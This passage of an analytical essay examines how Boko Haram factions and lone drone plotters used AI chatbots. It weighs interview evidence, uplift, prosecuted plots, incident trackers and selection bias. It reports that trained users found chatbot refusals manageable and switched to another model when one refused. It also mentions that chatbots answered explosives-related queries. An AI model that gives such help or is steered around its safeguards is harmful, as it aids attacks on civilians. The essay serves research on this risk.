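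Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions with foreign Islamic State operatives between 2023 and 2025, one of which brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and helped to set up accounts. One former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo during this training (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). Former JAS members said they had learned from different jihadist contacts.

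HSToday concludes that this organisation makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. If so, the group would depend less on particular people than the Islamic State did at Mosul. But the factions staffed the units with engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, who could judge whether an answer made sense and knew how to act on it. A unit that lost them would still have its laptops and subscriptions, but it is unclear how useful these would be to the remaining members.

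### How far to trust the accounts

Juelich told France 24 that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026). Her interviewees, whom ADF Magazine describes as mid-level commanders and technical specialists, are not a random sample of the group, because she reached them through years of contacts. Their seniority is useful for this subject, since lower ranks mostly couldn't use the tools, but it also means that the interviews over-represent the people closest to the AI units.

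Press reports disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, whereas Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) gives summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates are probably when the events described by the interviewees happened. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that one person could also speak about 2025. Most interviewees were therefore recalling events from at least several months earlier, and in some cases more than two years earlier.

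A former commander may also exaggerate how advanced his unit was, or attribute to a machine a decision he doesn't want to take responsibility for. The study relies on interviews rather than chat records, which would show exactly what was asked and answered. However, members of two rival factions described similar arrangements, and Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. This makes it unlikely that the AI units were made up, but it does much less to confirm any particular account of what a chatbot contributed.

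The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were far weaker than today's, and developers say their safeguards have since improved. Former members called refusals manageable, but Juelich did not test whether a trained user could still get past them. Her evidence therefore doesn't show whether the same units would now get more help or less.

Google disputes the significance of the findings. A spokesman, Karl Ryan, said the company's technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse", according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. That may be true of Gemini, but Google's reply doesn't cover the other five tools. A general hint that wouldn't help a beginner may also be enough for an experienced bomb-maker who is missing one detail. Google could strengthen its case by publishing what its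 experts examined, with the dangerous parts removed.

The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic describing their rules and their efforts to detect misuse. In the quoted passages, neither company denies that Boko Haram used its products. AI companies have also pointed out that some of the requests were for information with ordinary uses. Juelich accepts this for some requests, but told AFP that safeguards should have worked for those about explosives.

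The effect of an AI model's refusals also depends on the least careful company. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS brief, told The New York Times that terrorist groups are "mixing and matching" AI systems. If one model refuses a request, such a group loses only the time it takes to ask another.

### Use or uplift?

According to HSToday, the study puts no figure on the difference AI made to Boko Haram, and it doesn't argue that any of the group's attacks depended on AI. ASIS International nevertheless reads the findings as evidence that AI increased the group's capabilities. The former members believed they had benefited, describing more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units.

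One former commander recalled sending 200 fighters on an operation and losing 60. He said the group learned with the help of AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. The lesson may well have been useful, but losing 30% of the force would have given him a strong reason to try something else anyway. Whether AI provided uplift depends on what he would have done without it.

Juelich's most revealing case has nothing to do with drones. Trenches around military bases had stopped ISWAP's fighters, who had seen motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film and asked AI how to do it. They then practised until they could. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in the training and eight made the jump. If those were all the trainees, the share who died was:

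18 ÷ (18 + 8) ≈ 69%

The chatbot presumably supplied the explanation within minutes, but the group lost 18 people while learning to carry it out. Another former fighter told Juelich that trial and error can kill you, whereas AI "gives you accuracy". In this case, an accurate explanation did not spare the group the trial and error. The idea came from the film, and the group could continue only because it was willing to accept those losses and had others to replace the people it lost.

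This is relevant to the three-step example from the beginning, where information about the jump belonged to an easy step and practice was the limiting factor. The same may not hold for every task. A mechanic might be able to use instructions for repairing a captured weapon the same afternoon, in which case information could be most of what was missing.

The foreign trainers make it even harder to isolate the effect of AI. HSToday reports that Juelich thinks jihadist networks are spreading knowledge of AI much as they already spread expertise in weapons, drones and tactics. If the visitors who taught the use of chatbots, or others from the same network, also shared what they knew about bombs, the bombs might have improved without any chatbot. Comparing a camp that received only the AI training with one that received only the conventional kind would separate the two effects, but no such comparison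 exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrange one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that AI was worth having. The factions spent scarce money on subscriptions and assigned skilled people to the units, which armed groups don't usually do for a tool they think has little use. But organisations of every kind overinvest in new technology, and users who overestimate a tool would show the same enthusiasm. The group was also very dangerous long before it had chatbots. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to a figure quoted by ASIS International, and most of its history predates ChatGPT.

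The researchers DW interviewed for *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) disagree in a similar way. For Yuri Neves, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, the issue is whether AI gives people anything they could not have got elsewhere. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will find most information eventually. But he thinks speed and ease matter, and that a coach who answers questions is more dangerous than a manual. Juelich partly agrees with Hadley, because she considers step-by-step answers to specific questions new. Rueben Dass, whose work on lone attackers appeared earlier, doubts that faster information will make attacks more successful.

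Hadley's point about coaching is persuasive for desk tasks, but the motorcycle case favours Dass on physical skills, and drones involve both. DW also reports that researchers believe JNIM has used AI to help modify its drones. If so, the benefit hasn't been obvious from outside, given the long pause in new capabilities that Lyammouri and Milnes found.

Interviewees also told Juelich of some interest in mass-casualty weapons. The group's use of AI has nevertheless remained conventional, and ADF Magazine notes that neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 27 interviewees have years of experience in one of the world's deadliest insurgencies and are about as well placed as anyone to report a breakthrough, but the published accounts describe improvements to what the group already did.

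### Prosecuted drone plots

People who plot alone in countries at peace have no camp or unit to consult. Most of what is known about them comes from prosecutors.

In November 2024 US federal prosecutors charged a Tennessee man with planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville. According to the criminal complaint, he had a target and a plan but depended for the explosives on people who were undercover FBI employees. Agents arrested him as he prepared to launch. Months earlier he had told an informant that he wanted to carry out a mass shooting. The charges involve one drone and no AI or coordination software.

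The case is better evidence of intent than of capability. Someone who talks about shooting people and later settles on a power station has, if anything, moved away from mass casualties. The order of events also suggests that he was already set on violence and that the drone was one option among several. Without a drone, he might have given up or gone back to the idea of shooting people, which needed no explosives.

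Arizona prosecutors charged a 17-year-old in October 2024 with planning to attack a Pride event in Phoenix with explosives carried by a drone. Unlike the Nashville plan, this one targeted a crowd, so it is closer to a mass-casualty attack. After a decade of news about armed drones, it is no surprise that a teenager would think of such an attack. Because police arrested him before the event, it is unclear whether he could have carried out the plan.

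The idea of attacking with hobby aircraft is also older than modern consumer drones. In 2011 the FBI arrested a physics graduate in Massachusetts who wanted to attack the Pentagon and the US Capitol with explosives carried by large model aircraft. He had relevant training, a detailed plan and one aircraft, which was to navigate by satellite. An informant had drawn the FBI's attention to him, and undercover agents provided the explosives. In 2012 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. He obtained the aircraft and a way to steer it before modern chatbots existed and before DJI sold its best-known models. For him at least, the later fall in prices would only have removed an obstacle he had already overcome.

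A British case looks different because the plotter apparently meant to supply an organisation. In 2023 a jury in Birmingham convicted an engineering doctoral student of building a drone for the Islamic State. Police had found the drone in a search of his home in Coventry. He had the technical ability that most lone plotters lack, and prosecutors argued that he wanted to give the drone to a group that already had weapons and fighters. Someone in that position doesn't need to complete every step alone. He built a single drone and worked on it before chatbots were in wide use.

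In both American cases with undercover agents, the plotter could not get the explosives without help. That fits Brundage and colleagues' conclusion about controls on dangerous materials. It also suggests that better flight software would have made little difference to these two men. None of the four plots involved a swarm, and none got far enough to show whether many drones would have done more harm than one.

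### The tracker of AI-assisted plots

Tech Against Terrorism has listed more than 30 AI-assisted plots and attacks. In an article quoted by WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), Hadley describes AI as an "operational assistant" in these cases and counts at least 11 different tools. According to a notice from the German crime-prevention body Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), the cases are public and include violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, so the list could include a school shooter without a political cause.

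The published totals don't include a number for drones. A case on the list may have involved a drone that the summary doesn't mention, so the true number may not be zero. But the tracker can't support a claim that AI is already helping people carry out drone attacks.

The list's death toll of more than 70 limits how many of its attacks could have killed more than 50 people each. Two such attacks would account for at least 102 deaths, so if the total is close to 70, the list can contain at most one. The word "assistant" also covers a wide range of help. DW's examples of AI in attacks and suspected crimes include a 16-year-old in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT before stabbing classmates. A manifesto may help spread an attacker's message, but it doesn't make the weapon more dangerous.

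Broekaert and Webber, who keep a separate database, found a notable rise in 2025 in plots and attacks whose planners had used AI, according to Small Wars Journal. Part of any such rise is unavoidable, because as more people use chatbots, more attackers will too. In a hypothetical country with 50 plots every year, where plotters use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, an increase in that rate from 10% to 40% would raise the number of "AI-assisted" plots from 5 to 20 without increasing the total. Dass told DW to expect many more attacks that involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks because of it.

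### Groups and lone plotters

Boko Haram's AI units and the lone plotters seem to need different things from a chatbot. The units already had people who knew about weapons, and used AI to fill gaps. They could try an answer, see it fail and ask again. A lone person has nobody to check the answer and can't risk many failures, so the same reply is less useful to them in practice, even if more of it is new to them.

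Lone plotters, on the other hand, may have more to gain from chatbots. Dass told DW that the Islamic State used to rely on "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who encouraged and guided attackers over social media. Some lone actors now turn to ChatGPT for that support, though he doesn't think chatbots have replaced the human planners altogether. Someone with no contacts may have no adviser other than a chatbot, which is the strongest reason to expect uplift among individuals. That uplift would also matter in many cases. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) found that lone actors or small groups were behind most terrorist attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025.

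A chatbot leaves a written record that a human adviser might not. An expert quoted by DW told the British parliament that court filings increasingly document suspects' chats with language models. These logs are better evidence than an interview two years later, because they preserve what the person asked, what the model answered and when. They can help prevent attacks only if somebody reads them in time. DW reports that British Columbia is to sue OpenAI over its failure to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a mass school shooting.

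The controls likely to work also differ between the two kinds of attacker. Steph Guerra, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that cutting off key materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, while a well-funded group is harder to stop and may respond more to higher costs or a greater risk of capture. She was writing about biological threats, but her point about individuals fits the American drone plots, and her point about groups fits Boko Haram, whose trained users treated refusals as a nuisance.

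### Why foiled plots mislead

Police and courts learn of only some would-be attackers. World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* divides the 45 attacks that Europol recorded for 2025 into 22 completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. People who gave up before anyone noticed are in none of these groups, although they could best explain what makes an attack too hard.

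Some obstacles also expose people more than others. A plotter who lacks explosives has to steal them, make them or ask someone, and the someone may be an informant. A plotter who can't get software to work can go on trying in a bedroom. Take 100 would-be attackers, again with invented numbers:

| What they lack | Number | Caught by police | Share of all | Share of court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
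| Explosives | 50 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Working software | 50 | 5 | 50% | 20% |

Anyone who read only the 25 court cases would conclude that explosives are the main obstacle by four to one, when the two obstacles are equally common. The American prosecutions could mislead in the same way. Explosives may really be the main obstacle for most lone plotters, and the controls on them are an independent reason to think so. But a run of undercover operations in which the FBI offered explosives would look much the same whether or not that were true.

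Cases built on undercover operations are also hard to interpret, because the agents supply what the suspect lacks. The record shows that a person was willing to go ahead once somebody had handed over the explosives, but not whether they would otherwise have found a real supplier, waited for years, or lost interest. Defence lawyers tend to argue that their client could never have managed it alone, and prosecutors that the danger was real. Neither claim can be tested after the arrest.

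The bias can hide capable plotters as well as failed ones. Careless people talk too much and get caught early, so a sample of foiled plots makes plotters look less able than they are. Someone careful enough to avoid informants would enter the record only by attacking. Completed attacks are a partial check on this. If many capable people were secretly preparing drone attacks, some should have succeeded by now in countries at peace, and Dass found that most lone actors' drone plots have failed. That is moderately reassuring about the past ten years, but less so about a period in which AI models can write flight software that the plotters of 2011 and 2024 would have had to write themselves or do without.
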